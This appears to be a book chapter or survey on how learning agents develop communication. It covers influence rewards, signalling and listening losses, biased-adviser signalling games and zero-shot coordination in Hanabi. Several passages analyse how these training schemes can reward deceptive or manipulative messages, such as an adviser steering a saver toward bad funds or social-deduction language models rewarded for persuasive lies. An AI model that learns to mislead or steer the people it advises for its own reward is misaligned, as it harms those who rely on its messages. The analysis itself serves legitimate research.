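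If a listener can either pick apples or clean the river, and picks apples 90% of the time after a particular message but 50% of the time on average, the speaker's influence is 0.53 bits. In the experiment with messages, the program read these probabilities directly from the listener's network, so training was not fully separate. In another experiment, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and calculated its influence from those predictions, but there was no message channel.

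The tests used two games in which five agents each collect apples for themselves. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while it is cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when the agents pick too many. Every agent does better if they all cooperate, but each can gain by leaving the cleaning or the restraint to the others, so these are mixed-motive games, unlike the prisoners' riddle.

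| Method | Total reward in Cleanup | Total reward in Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary independent learning | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier method that penalises unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence through visible actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence estimated from a learned model of the others | 392 | 588 |

Agents with a message channel but no influence reward earned less than the influence agents for most of training. The totals don't show who benefited, so Jaques and colleagues also compared 100 training set-ups in each game. Agents whose actions responded more to messages tended to earn more themselves, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This is consistent with the messages being useful, but agents that had simply learned better might also have listened more.

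Jaques and colleagues attribute the benefit to the listener's freedom to ignore messages. Because the listener's actions are trained only on its own reward, it should change what it does only when a message helps it earn more. They also note that their agents met repeatedly, so a speaker that sent unreliable messages would have lost its influence. They warn that this may not hold in one-off encounters.

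The explanation is plausible, but the experiment tested it only lightly. In Cleanup, the best results came with α = 0, so the messages were trained on influence alone. A speaker trained this way has no incentive to lie to get more apples. In Harvest, the speaker's own reward also counted, but influence was weighted nearly five times as heavily.

### Separate pushes for speaker and listener

Eccles and colleagues tried the influence reward in two cooperative tasks and found no significant benefit. They point out that for a fixed listener, the most influential messages need not depend on anything the speaker has seen. If Revere reacts strongly to two lanterns, the sexton can earn the reward by hanging two lanterns on random nights.

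Their alternative gives each agent an extra loss, a quantity that training tries to make small. The speaker's loss is

L_signal = −λ · H(m) + (H(m | x) − H_target)².

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. H(m) is the entropy of the speaker's messages overall, and H(m | x) is their average entropy once we know the speaker's history x. Their difference is the mutual information between message and history. Maximising it directly worked badly, partly because a speaker close to one deterministic code can't move gradually to another. The researchers therefore set H_target to about half its possible maximum. If both routes were equally likely, a sexton who used the right number of lanterns on 89% of nights would satisfy this loss, and the lanterns would convey 0.5 bits of information about the route.

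The listener's loss is

L_listen = −Σ |π(a | x) − π̄(a | x′)|,

where π gives the listener's action probabilities with the messages included, and π̄ is an estimate of its average behaviour when the messages are missing from its history. The estimate comes from running the same network with zeros in place of the messages. A listener that goes north with probability 0.9 after a message and 0.5 without it scores −0.8.

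In the first task, each agent saw a handwritten digit. The speaker sent one of 20 messages, and the listener had to name the sum of the two digits. A listener guessing without a message is right one time in ten. In the second task, Treasure Hunt, one agent could see treasure at the end of a tunnel but never reach it, while the other could reach it but had to search four tunnels. Each row of the table covers 50 training runs.

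| Extra loss | Digits: runs with useful communication | Treasure Hunt: runs better than any without a channel | Treasure Hunt: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Listening | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

The order of events in the digit task supports the explanation that each loss, by changing one agent's behaviour, gives the other agent something to learn from. With the listening loss, the speaker's potential gain from choosing better messages rose first, and the listener's potential gain from using them rose later. With the signalling loss, the order was reversed.

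The codes were often crude. In a typical run of Treasure Hunt, the speaker reported only on the rightmost tunnel, and its main symbol for treasure there was right about 75% of the time. The listener was clearly using the messages, because when the researchers replaced them all with that symbol, it reached the tunnel in 36 steps on average instead of 101.

### Messages that describe what the speaker saw

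Any variation in the messages satisfies a signalling loss, even if it reflects things that don't matter to the task. In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021) instead require the speaker's message to contain enough information to reconstruct what the speaker saw. They use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it from the compressed version.

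1. An image network turns the speaker's view o into a list of numbers φ(o).
2. An encoder compresses φ(o) into a message of ten binary symbols, which allows 1,024 different messages.
3. A decoder inside the speaker uses the message to produce a reconstruction φ̂(o).
4. Training reduces the squared error ‖φ(o) − φ̂(o)‖². The reward from the task does not train the choice of message.
5. The listener receives the message and learns from its reward how to act on it.

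Each agent trains its own autoencoder, so different speakers may use different symbols for the same thing. The listener still has to learn what the symbols mean, but the speaker's code no longer changes with every reward.

One of the three test games, RedBlueDoors, gives both agents a reward of 1 if they open a red door and then a blue one. If they open the blue door first, the game ends and they get no reward. In the second, each agent sees a photograph and must identify the type of object in the other's photograph. In the third, three agents look for a goal in a maze, and performance is measured by how many steps they need to find it.

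| Method | Photographs: average reward | RedBlueDoors: average reward | Maze: steps to finish | RedBlueDoors: gain from the channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | 0.082 | 0.123 | 169.0 | |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0.099 | 0.174 | 184.8 | −0.030 |
| With signalling and listening losses | 0.142 | 0.729 | 158.0 | 0.552 |
| Autoencoded messages | 0.348 | 0.984 | 103.5 | 0.807 |

The reported gains don't exactly equal the differences between the average rewards, but the discrepancy is within the gains' margins of error, and both give the same ranking.

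Lin and colleagues then tried to improve the autoencoding speaker by also training its messages for reward. Although the agents shared a goal, performance fell in two of the games and stayed about the same in the maze. Neither longer training nor alternating between the two kinds of training helped. They suspect that rewarding the speaker brings back the original problem of each agent learning from another that keeps changing.

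### An adviser with something to gain

Most of these experiments gave the speaker and the listener the same reward. To see what the remedies would do under a conflict of interest, we can apply them to the adviser and the saver. Half of all funds are good, a good fund earns the saver 1, and a bad one loses the saver 1.

Suppose the adviser earns 1 for every purchase plus 1 for every bit of influence, and the saver follows every recommendation. If the adviser says "buy" about a fraction x of funds, each "buy" carries log₂(1/x) bits of influence and each "don't buy" carries log₂(1/(1 − x)). At x = 2/3, both messages earn the adviser about 1.58, so it has no reason to change the proportions. The influence reward therefore stops the adviser from recommending everything, but the calculation doesn't depend on which funds are good. If the adviser recommends all the good funds and a third of the bad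 ones, the saver gains 1/3 on average. If it recommends all the bad funds and a third of the good ones, the saver loses 1/3 on average and the adviser earns just as much, at least until the saver notices. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) also observes that agents can earn the influence reward by changing others' actions whether or not anyone benefits.

The signalling loss has the same weakness, because an adviser who says "buy" only about bad funds provides as much information as one who says it only about good ones. The listening loss can do harm. A saver who would lose 3 on a bad fund, for example, does best to ignore the half-candid adviser. Following the advice loses the saver 1/4 on average but lowers the listening loss by 3/4, so if that loss has a weight above 1/3, training will teach the saver to follow. Jaques and colleagues based their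 account on agents being free to ignore messages, and the listening loss removes that freedom. Eccles and colleagues recognised that signalling and listening can both make an agent easier to exploit, and left open how well their method would work when interests conflict. Switching the losses off once the agents use the channel would at least let the saver go back to judging the advice by its results.

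Autoencoding offers more protection, because the commission never trains the messages. An adviser that reports whatever it sees can't learn to call a bad fund good. It could still learn to look only at the flattering parts of a fund's accounts, because reward still trains its actions. Its messages also leave out anything its image network discards, since they describe only the features that network extracts. More importantly, someone has to choose this training, and the saver has to know about it. In the game with a bias of 0.1, an adviser who could commit to the truth would gain on average, so an owner might agree to such training if savers could verify it. Lin and colleagues limit their results to cooperative settings and warn that adversaries could use better communication to lie and manipulate.

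### Paying for the right effect

Later work has kept these ideas but often specifies which effect on the listener to reward. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to play a version of *Among Us*, in which a group of crewmates must identify a hidden imposter who is killing them. After each discussion message, the program polls every crewmate on whom they would vote for. A listening objective trains the crewmates to predict the true imposter from what they have heard, and a speaking objective rewards each crewmate for moving the others' beliefs towards the true imposter. Using both objectives doubled the crewmates' win rate compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

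This fixes the main fault of the plain influence reward, since a persuasive accusation against an innocent player now lowers the speaker's reward. However, it rewards correct beliefs rather than true statements, so a crewmate who invented a sighting of the real imposter would be rewarded as much as an honest witness whose report was equally convincing. The method also requires the training program to know who the imposter is.

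*Bridging Blind Spots With Words* (2026) uses a similar reward for models that see a scene from different viewpoints and describe it to a listener. The speakers' shared reward is the probability that the listener assigns to the correct answer. The listener's network stays fixed during training, so the speakers don't have to adapt to a changing listener.

Researchers still use new forms of the older remedies in cooperative teams. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) adds an estimate of the messages' impact to a team's shared reward, and treats messages that arrive intact separately from those the channel has degraded. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests fidelity at the listener instead of the speaker. Its decoders measure how much missing information each agent can recover from the messages,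 and a language model uses the results to revise the protocol. Hu and Krishnamachari pass errors back only through the messages that their simulated radio link delivered, and use signalling and listening as checks instead of training losses. Communication raised the average reward from −2.55 to −1.11 in a hunting game and from −9.45 to −8.45 in a tree-felling game.

Researchers have also rewarded influence in games where some players benefit from deception. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, first rewarded language models only for winning, which for players on the hidden side could mean misleading the group. The results were erratic. In *Werewolf*, the average reward reached about 0.88 during training but ended at about 0.38. More specific rewards worked better. One model's accuracy at identifying the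 hidden teams in *Avalon* rose from about 55% to 78%, and models also learned to steer votes when the reward measured that effect directly. Human observers rated the trained players as more persuasive and more socially useful. But a reward for steering votes encourages successful lies as much as sound arguments, unless it also depends on which way the votes should go.

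## What happens when speaker and listener each learn for themselves

If one company trains an advice program and another trains the assistant that a saver relies on, each program will normally learn only from its own payoff, with no extra reward for signalling or listening. The equilibria calculated earlier show how much the two programs could communicate, but not whether they would learn to reach an equilibrium. In simulations, some pairs have settled close to the most informative equilibrium, and some have left the channel unused. Others have never settled but have communicated more than any equilibrium allows.

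### Free messages under natural selection

Evolution is a simple form of learning. More successful strategies become more common without anyone reasoning about them. Suppose that every sexton in a population always hangs one lantern and every Revere always prepares for land, but a few Reveres would prepare for sea if they saw two lanterns. Since nobody hangs two, this habit doesn't affect how well those Reveres do, and it can spread by chance. Once it is common, a sexton who hangs two lanterns for sea does better than the others, and the code takes over. A perfect code can't be displaced this way, because anyone who departs from it immediately does worse.

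Karl Wärneryd gave a general version of this argument in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Evolutionary Stability* (1993). If the players have identical interests and never randomise, only fully informative equilibria pass a weak test of evolutionary stability.

Without the ban on randomising, speakers and listeners can get stuck with an inferior language. Suppose there are three equally likely states and three messages. Speakers send A in states 1 and 2, and in state 3 they sometimes send B and sometimes C. Listeners guess between states 1 and 2 when they hear A, so they are right two thirds of the time overall. Reserving C for state 2 would be better, but a speaker who tries this alone finds that listeners take C to mean state 3, and a listener who tries it alone misreads the speakers who do mean state 3. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) cites Christina Pawlowitsch's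 2008 result that evolution can get stuck at inferior languages even when interests are identical.

Godfrey-Smith and Martínez asked how much common interest is needed for informative signalling. They sampled a large number of signalling games by computer and measured how closely the speaker and listener agreed in ranking the possible acts in each state. The share of games with at least one informative equilibrium rose steadily with this agreement. A few games had one even when the measured agreement was zero. These results concern which equilibria exist, so they don't show that a population would reach them.

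*Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023) reports that Blume, Kim and Sobel (1993) found that when the game of the biased adviser has an evolutionarily stable outcome, it is the most informative equilibrium. Later work reached the same equilibrium by letting players repeatedly switch to their best responses.

All these results look for a place where change stops. Elliott Wagner (2012), in *Deterministic Chaos and the Evolution of Meaning*, studied a signalling game in which it never does. Speaker and listener have exactly opposite interests, with payoffs like those of rock-paper-scissors, so no equilibrium gives the messages any meaning. The populations follow the replicator dynamic,

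change in xᵢ = xᵢ · (uᵢ − ū),

where xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, uᵢ is that strategy's payoff and ū is the population's average payoff. The shares move chaotically and never converge, and along the way the messages carry some information about the state. Listeners keep moving towards whatever pattern the speakers currently show, while the speakers keep moving away from it.

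Such motion is easy to miss, as rock-paper-scissors without messages shows. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) starts the replicator dynamic with the three moves at shares of 40%, 35% and 25%. The product of the shares stays constant, so the shares circle the equilibrium forever. The average payoff is zero throughout, so a researcher who plotted only payoffs would think that learning had finished.

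### A speaker that learns from its payoffs

Calvano and colleagues studied these questions in the Crawford-Sobel game, with a Q-learning algorithm as the speaker. They had in mind services such as Airbnb, which suggests prices to hosts who are free to ignore them. The game has K evenly spaced states from 0 to 1, and K messages. The speaker keeps a table of estimates Q(x, m) of the payoff it gets from sending message m in state x.

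1. Chance draws a state x.
2. The speaker usually picks a message with probability proportional to e^(Q(x, m)/τ), so messages with higher estimates are more likely. The number τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly it favours them. With a small probability ε, it picks a message entirely at random.
3. The listener takes the action that is best given the speaker's current habits, which is the average of the states that could have produced the message.
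4. The speaker receives a payoff u and moves its estimate part of the way towards it: Q(x, m) ← Q(x, m) + α · [u − Q(x, m)], where α is the learning rate.

The listener knows the probabilities in step 2 but can't tell whether a particular message was an experiment. It also doesn't try to train the speaker by rewarding some messages and punishing others, which is a reasonable assumption if the listener is one of many customers.

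When the speaker and listener share a goal, babbling does not last. Suppose the speaker happens to send some message slightly more often in state 0.2 than in other states. The listener's response to it moves slightly from 0.5 towards 0.2. The message now brings a higher reward in state 0.2, so the speaker sends it more often there, and a lower reward in distant states, so the speaker stops sending it there. This process could not start in the earlier example, because Revere had only two actions and a slight change in belief left his choice the same, whereas here any change in belief shifts the listener's action.

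Calvano and colleagues prove that, as the experimentation becomes rare, the codes that the speaker can settle on are exactly the equilibria with three properties:

- The states that share a message form an unbroken run.
- The middle state, 0.5, shares its messages with no other state. Any message that the speaker has stopped using still turns up at random, equally often in every state, so the listener answers it with 0.5. In the middle state that is the perfect response, and the speaker learns to use it.
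- Neighbouring groups differ in size by at most one state. If a group of four sits next to a group of two, the speaker at the border is exactly indifferent between their messages. A Q-learner would then send both, which pulls the smaller group's response closer to the border state and the larger group's response further away. The border state changes sides, leaving two groups of three.

These properties limit how bad the learned code can be. With 21 states, the least informative code they permit divides the states, from bottom to top, into groups of 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Its expected loss is 0.0018, compared with 0.0917 under babbling, so it achieves 98% of the gain from full revelation. This minimum percentage rises towards 100% as the number of states grows.

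The speaker secured between 98.0% and 99.5% in 1,000 simulated runs that started from babbling, and between 98.5% and 99.7% in 1,000 that started from full revelation. No run ended with full revelation, even though that would have been best for both players.

Experimentation can keep the speaker from learning to reveal every state. Suppose that the speaker does reveal every state but sends a random message one time in ten. The listener allows for this and responds to the message for state x with 0.9x + 0.05. In state 0.05, the truthful message leads to a response of 0.095, while the message for state 0 leads to exactly 0.05. The speaker therefore learns to exaggerate towards the ends of the scale, and the extreme states begin to merge. In the simulations, only one message in a thousand was purely random, too few to have this effect. But the temperature starts high, so early choices are close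 to random, and the groups of states that form then are equilibria in which the speaker can get stuck. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the temperature very slowly, the speaker nearly always left these equilibria and learned to reveal every state.

### Why a biased speaker never settles

Calvano and colleagues prove that if the learning process settles, it settles close to an equilibrium of the ordinary game. They also prove that when the bias b exceeds half the distance between neighbouring states (0.025 with 21 states), the speaker has zero probability of settling on any equilibrium, provided that experiments are rare but never stop, so it keeps changing its code forever.

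This happens because the equilibrium leaves some messages unused. With a bias of 0.1, the best equilibrium of the continuous game uses two messages, and the listener responds with 0.15 or 0.65. In ordinary equilibrium theory, the listener can respond to all other messages in any way that keeps the speaker from using them. But a speaker that never stops experimenting sends the unused messages at random in every state, so the listener must respond to them with about 0.5. When the state is 0.4, the speaker wants exactly 0.5 and finds it much better than 0.65, so it starts to use one of these messages and the equilibrium breaks down.

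The speaker could use the spare messages as synonyms for those already in use, but that doesn't last either. If it happens to send one of two synonyms slightly more often in the higher states of a group, the listener responds to that synonym with a higher action. The speaker then has more reason to send it in those states, and the group splits.

In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, a threshold appears. The states above it form one or more stable groups, each with its own message. Below it, the speaker comes close to revealing every state, but the messages keep moving between states, in what Calvano and colleagues call an "escalator" pattern:

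1. In each state below the threshold, the speaker learns to send the message of a higher state, because it wants a higher action.
2. Nobody is left below the lowest state to take over its message, so only random experiments still produce it.
3. The listener's response to this abandoned message drifts towards 0.5.
4. The speaker adopts it in states near the middle, which thereby shake off the lower states that had been imitating them.
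5. The lower states climb again, and another message falls out of use.

A calculation like the one behind the interval formula suggests where the threshold should lie. Suppose the speaker reveals every state below c and sends one shared message for all states above it. In a state just below c, the speaker wants a response of about c + b. Revealing the state leads to a response of about c, which is b too low, while the shared message leads to (1 + c)/2. The speaker sends the shared message unless that response is at least b too high, which requires the top group to be at least 4b long. If the group is longer than that, the speaker does better in the group's lowest states by sending the message for a state just below c. The threshold should therefore be near 1 − 4b, which is 0.6 for a bias of 0.1.

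If the speaker revealed every state below 0.6 perfectly, the listener's expected loss would be 0.4³/12, or about 0.005, compared with 0.031 in the best equilibrium. The simulated speaker reveals less than this because some states below 0.6 share messages, but both players still did better than in the best equilibrium at every bias that Calvano and colleagues report.

The speaker also gains, even though it keeps trying to push the listener's action upwards. Its expected loss is still the listener's loss plus b², because that relation holds whenever the listener responds optimally, even if the speaker is not playing an equilibrium strategy.

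The proof shows only that learning fails to settle. The claim that the cycles are more informative than the best equilibrium rests on simulations, and the result depends on how quickly the speaker stops experimenting. When the speaker was biased, reducing experimentation more slowly lowered its final payoff, but when the two sides shared a goal, the slower reduction led to full revelation. A designer who doesn't know whether the two sides' interests differ therefore can't choose a speed that is right in both cases.

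The moving code would also be hard for a person to follow. In further simulations, Calvano and colleagues gave each message a natural meaning, either by slightly penalising departures from it or by adding some listeners who took messages literally. The same patterns appeared, and the speaker tended to settle on using messages with their natural meanings.

### When both sides learn

Condorelli and Furlan had the listener learn too. Both agents keep a table of estimates and update it by the rule in step 4 above, at the same learning rate. The game has six states (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), six messages and eleven actions, and the randomness in both agents' choices gradually falls towards zero. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 biases from 0 to 0.5. Every run converged, typically within a million rounds.

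Most pairs ended in an equilibrium. Where they missed one, an agent could still have gained at most about 0.00085 on average by changing its behaviour. The agents communicated less as the bias grew, but they didn't babble unless babbling was the only equilibrium.

To see how well they did, we can work out the best equilibrium for six states. The speaker's choice at each boundary requires every group to contain at least 20b − 2 more states than the group below it, which gives the following codes:

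| Bias b | States that share a message in the best equilibrium | Listener's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | None | 0 |
| Above 0.1, up to 0.15 | 0.2 and 0.4; 0.6 to 1 | 0.017 |
| Above 0.15, up to 0.2 | 0 and 0.2; 0.4 to 1 | 0.037 |
| Above 0.2, up to 0.3 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.067 |
| Above 0.3 | All | 0.117 |

For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the agents reached either the best equilibrium or the second best. As the bias approached a level at which the best code stops being an equilibrium, they tended to switch early to the code that replaces it. They fell further short of what was possible when their interests were closer. Full revelation is an equilibrium for any bias up to 0.1, but they reached it only when the bias was almost zero. By a bias of about 0.05, they had already switched to the three-message code in the second row.

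Condorelli and Furlan suggest that the early switches happen when the speaker is nearly indifferent between the two equilibria. That can't be true of its average payoff, because both losses include the same b², so the three-message code stays 0.02 better than the next one at any bias. But as the bias grows, the speaker has less reason to keep to the code at a boundary. Under the three-message code in state 0.4, the speaker can get a response of 0.3 or 0.8. With a bias of 0.11, its ideal response is 0.51, so 0.3 is clearly better. With a bias of 0.15, its ideal is 0.55, which is exactly halfway between the two. Close to that point, a few noisy estimates could easily lead it to send the wrong message.

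More experimentation brought the agents closer to the best equilibrium. Extra messages slowed learning but otherwise made little difference. With only three messages, the agents usually found the most informative code possible. The findings also held for three or nine states and for other ways of measuring losses.

The one worrying exception occurred when low states were more common than high ones. The listener then earned less than it would have by ignoring the speaker, while the speaker earned more than under babbling. By the definition used here, those messages were unhelpful, even though the listener had learned from its own payoffs. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, but they suspect that the listener sometimes had several equally good actions, which may have let the speaker steer its choice among them.

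### Bargaining networks

Before these studies of the Crawford-Sobel game, most evidence on agents with conflicting rewards came from neural networks, and it was discouraging. In *Emergent communication through negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of agents to bargain over how to divide a set of items. Each agent had private values for the items, so both could gain from a good division, but each wanted a larger share. They could communicate through one channel whose messages had a built-in meaning in the game, and another that carried arbitrary symbols, which could be sent without penalty and had no meaning at first.

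In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, agents rewarded only for their own share learned to negotiate fairly through a channel whose messages already had meaning, but couldn't use arbitrary symbols effectively. Prosocial agents, which also cared about the other's payoff, learned to use the symbols and found an optimal way to negotiate. The paper takes these results to suggest that language needs cooperation to emerge.

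That conclusion was too broad. In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on a version of the Crawford-Sobel game in which the states lie on a circle, and found that the networks communicated even when the speaker was biased. A circle has no highest state, so a speaker can always exaggerate without reaching an upper limit. Nobody has worked out the equilibria of this version, as Condorelli and Furlan point out, so the results don't show how close the agents came to the theoretical limit.

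Noukhovitch and colleagues also returned to the negotiation game and found that communication emerged only if both agents benefited from it. After a slight change to the game, competing agents did learn to communicate. The 2018 failure therefore looks less like a general limit on selfish learners. A bargainer that reveals which items it values most may simply have to give up more to get them, which leaves it no reason to reveal them.

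### Must communication be an equilibrium to last?

Garrido-Merchán argues from equilibrium theory that an informative protocol "will not survive training, whatever the architecture" if it is not an equilibrium. On this view, the bias sets a hard limit on communication that a wider channel can't raise, and a coarse code after training is the correct result rather than a failure of the algorithm.

Condorelli and Furlan's results largely fit this claim, and Calvano and colleagues' results don't. In the latter's simulations with a bias, no particular code survives, just as Garrido-Merchán would expect. But informative communication survives, because each code gives way to another informative one, and the total exceeds the supposed limit. The two experiments differ in several ways:

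| | Calvano and colleagues | Condorelli and Furlan |
|---|---|---|
| Listener | Always responds in the best way to the current code | Learns at the same rate as the speaker |
| Speaker's experiments | Become rare but never stop | Die away |
| States | 21 | 6 |
| Listener's actions | Any number | 11 |
| Result with a bias | Endless cycle, more informative than the best equilibrium | Usually an equilibrium, often the best or second best |

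How fast the listener learns matters because a changing code is useful only to someone who keeps up with it. Suppose the sexton uses one lantern for land on odd days and two lanterns for land on even days. If Revere knows the day's code, he learns the route every time and receives 1 bit. If he knows only the long-run record, he receives 0 bits, because each signal goes with each route equally often. Calvano and colleagues prove that their results about where learning can settle still hold when the listener has to learn, as long as it adapts much faster than the speaker. They conjecture that a listener slower than the speaker would get less information and that communication might collapse into babbling.

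Experimentation determines how the listener responds to unused messages. If the agents never stop experimenting, the response to those messages stays near 0.5, which gives the speaker a reason to leave any equilibrium. If experimentation dies away, the agents can settle at a point where the speaker has no reason to send an unused message. Codes may also last in Condorelli and Furlan's game because the list of actions is short, so a slight difference in how the speaker uses two synonyms needn't change the listener's best action. Neither paper shows which of these differences is decisive.

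The disagreement also depends on what counts as communication surviving. Garrido-Merchán's claim is about fixed points, where the code stops changing, while Calvano and colleagues measure payoffs when it is still changing. Later chapters of Garrido-Merchán's book explain why fixed points may be the wrong place to look. In matching pennies, where one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, players who always respond to their opponent's past average never stop switching. At every step, an opponent who knew the next move could exploit it fully, yet after 20,000 steps the average frequency of heads is 0.5025, close to the equilibrium value of 1/2. The book also cites a theorem by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell (2003) showing that, in a broad class of simple learning rules where players don't know each other's payoffs, no rule reaches equilibrium in every game.

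The strict claim therefore holds for a code that has stopped changing, but it is not a reliable limit on what learning agents can tell each other. It could also mislead someone trying to infer the bias from the communication. Suppose a researcher measures an expected loss of 0.005 for a listener that keeps up with a cycling speaker. If the researcher assumes that the two are in the best equilibrium, they would use the earlier table to infer a bias between 0.01 and 0.04, although the true bias in the idealised cycle calculated above is 0.1.

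## Partners with the same goal but no shared code

The sextons and Reveres who swapped partners had the same goal but no shared code. With two states, they were still right half the time on average, but with more states they would be right less often.

When there are n equally likely states and n messages, a perfect code gives every state its own message. There are n! = n · (n − 1) · … · 1 such codes, which is 2 for two states, 6 for three and 3,628,800 for ten. If the speaker and the listener each hold one drawn independently at random, the listener is equally likely to read the speaker's message as any of the n states, whatever the true state is. The listener is therefore right with probability 1/n, the same as by guessing.

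With three states, we can fix the speaker's code and compare it with each of the listener's six possible codes. One matches in all three states, three match in exactly one state, and two never match. On average, the codes match in (3 + 3 · 1 + 0)/6 = 1 of the three states.

If some states are more common than others, a listener who trusts a stranger's messages can do worse than one who always guesses the most common state. Suppose one of ten states occurs half the time. A listener who ignores the messages and always prepares for that state is right half the time, while one who interprets them using an unrelated code is right one time in ten on average. The messages don't help this second listener, even though the speaker means well and anyone who knew the speaker's code could identify the state exactly. A listener who treats all n! codes as equally likely avoids this loss. Averaged over those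 codes, every message is equally likely in every state, so by Bayes' rule the messages don't change the listener's beliefs.

A designer who trains both agents together never notices this problem, because each of the n! codes earns the full reward. Garrido-Merchán observes that treating such a game as a single planner's problem preserves the best achievable payoff but loses the information about which of several equally good joint actions each agent will pick.

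### Testing agents with strangers

Researchers use cross-play to expose the problem, pairing agents from separate runs of the same training method. Zero-shot coordination is the task of doing well in such a first meeting, with no time to learn about the partner. The designers may agree beforehand on a training method, but not on the behaviour it produces.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the task with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they receive its reward, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they receive nothing. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine levers worth 1, so two agents from separate training runs match about one time in nine and receive 0.11 on average. They would receive 0.9 if both pulled the tenth lever, the only one that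 both can single out, but ordinary training never chooses it.

Their method, Other-Play, makes the agents find that lever:

1. List the game's symmetries, which are the relabellings of states, observations and actions that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. Here they are all the ways of swapping the nine better levers among themselves.
2. At the start of each training game, draw a random relabelling for each agent.
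3. Let each agent observe and act through its own relabelling, so that it plays with a partner who may have broken every tie differently.
4. Adjust the agents to raise their reward, and repeat.

Ordinary training maximises J(π¹, π²), the expected reward of two policies that train together. Other-Play maximises the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over the relabellings φ. An agent that always pulls a particular 1-point lever earns an average of 1/9, and one that pulls the odd lever earns 0.9.

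The harder test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and use a limited number of hints to tell each other what they hold. The maximum score is 25. The five colours are interchangeable, so Hu and colleagues used permutations of the colours as their symmetries. They trained twelve agents with each method and paired them in every combination.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score in cross-play |
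|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Ordinary, with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Ordinary, plus practice at predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| The same, with Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The ordinary agents had developed private conventions. One used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but a partner from another run took it to mean "play your second card". *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives a similar example, in which an agent hints "blue" to make its partner play the leftmost card.

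Twenty members of a board game club also each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with an earlier agent trained in the ordinary way. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the earlier one, but they still lost all their lives in 45% of the games with the Other-Play agent.

Other-Play removes only the conventions that depend on which colour is which. An agent can still learn that a hint about any colour means "play your fifth card", and one of the agents did. Other-Play also needs a list of the symmetries, which is computationally hard to find in general. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, avoided the list by training a ladder of agents, each of which learns the best response to the one below it. Hu and colleagues had tried a similar ladder and scored no more than about 2.5 in cross-play, but Cui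 and colleagues trained all the levels at once and got competitive results. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) instead learns a wider class of transformations, which need only preserve the expected score. Applying eleven of them to agents trained with this method lowered the score only from 23.59 to 23.34, so the transformations nearly preserved it.

### What can break the tie

Agents that have never trained together can still use hints in Hanabi, because a hint about blue cards shows which cards are blue. Cheap-talk symbols have no built-in meaning, so swapping any two of them leaves the game unchanged and any equilibrium still an equilibrium. All n! permutations of the n messages therefore count as symmetries, and a listener that trains with Other-Play hears every message equally often in every state and learns to ignore them all. Communication also fails in a ladder of agents, where each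 agent responds to the one below. The lowest speaker's symbols carry no information, so the listener above it ignores them, and no speaker higher up has a reason to signal.

Strangers can agree on a code only if something visible to both distinguishes the messages, something else distinguishes the states, and both have the same reason to match the two up. Suppose the army comes by land six times in ten, and every lantern burns one unit of oil. Using one lantern for land and two for sea burns 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 2 = 1.4 units a night on average, while the opposite code burns 1.6. A sexton and a Revere who have never met can both work out that the first code is cheaper. In general, if two states have probabilities p and q and two messages cost c and d, the codes differ in average cost by

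(p − q) · (d − c).

The difference is zero if the states are equally common or if the messages cost the same, so this method needs both the states' frequencies and the messages' costs to differ.

Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, built a game on this principle. A robot, the speaker, moves to a spot on a grid to tell a camera, the listener, which of five goals it has in mind. Longer moves use more energy, and the commonest goal comes up 44% of the time. Their algorithm also finds the symmetries for itself:

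1. Start with no relabellings, and train several speaker–listener pairs separately.
2. If the agents do as well with strangers as with their own partners, stop.
3. Otherwise, take every two pairs and search for a relabelling that turns one pair's behaviour into the other's. Keep it if the match is close.
4. Train new pairs by Other-Play with all the relabellings found so far, and return to step 2.

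The idea behind the third step is that a training run that produced one code could just as easily have produced any symmetric version of it, so differences between equally successful runs show which choices were arbitrary.

When ten possible moves all had different costs, there was a single best code, and the best tenth of ordinary training runs scored 0.96 with partners they had not trained with. The score is the average probability that the listener gave to the right goal. In a harder version, one move had the lowest cost and the other sixteen fell into four groups of four, with equal costs within each group.

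| Method, harder version | With training partner | With a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary training, best tenth of runs | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Other-Play, given the symmetries | 0.93 | 0.93 |
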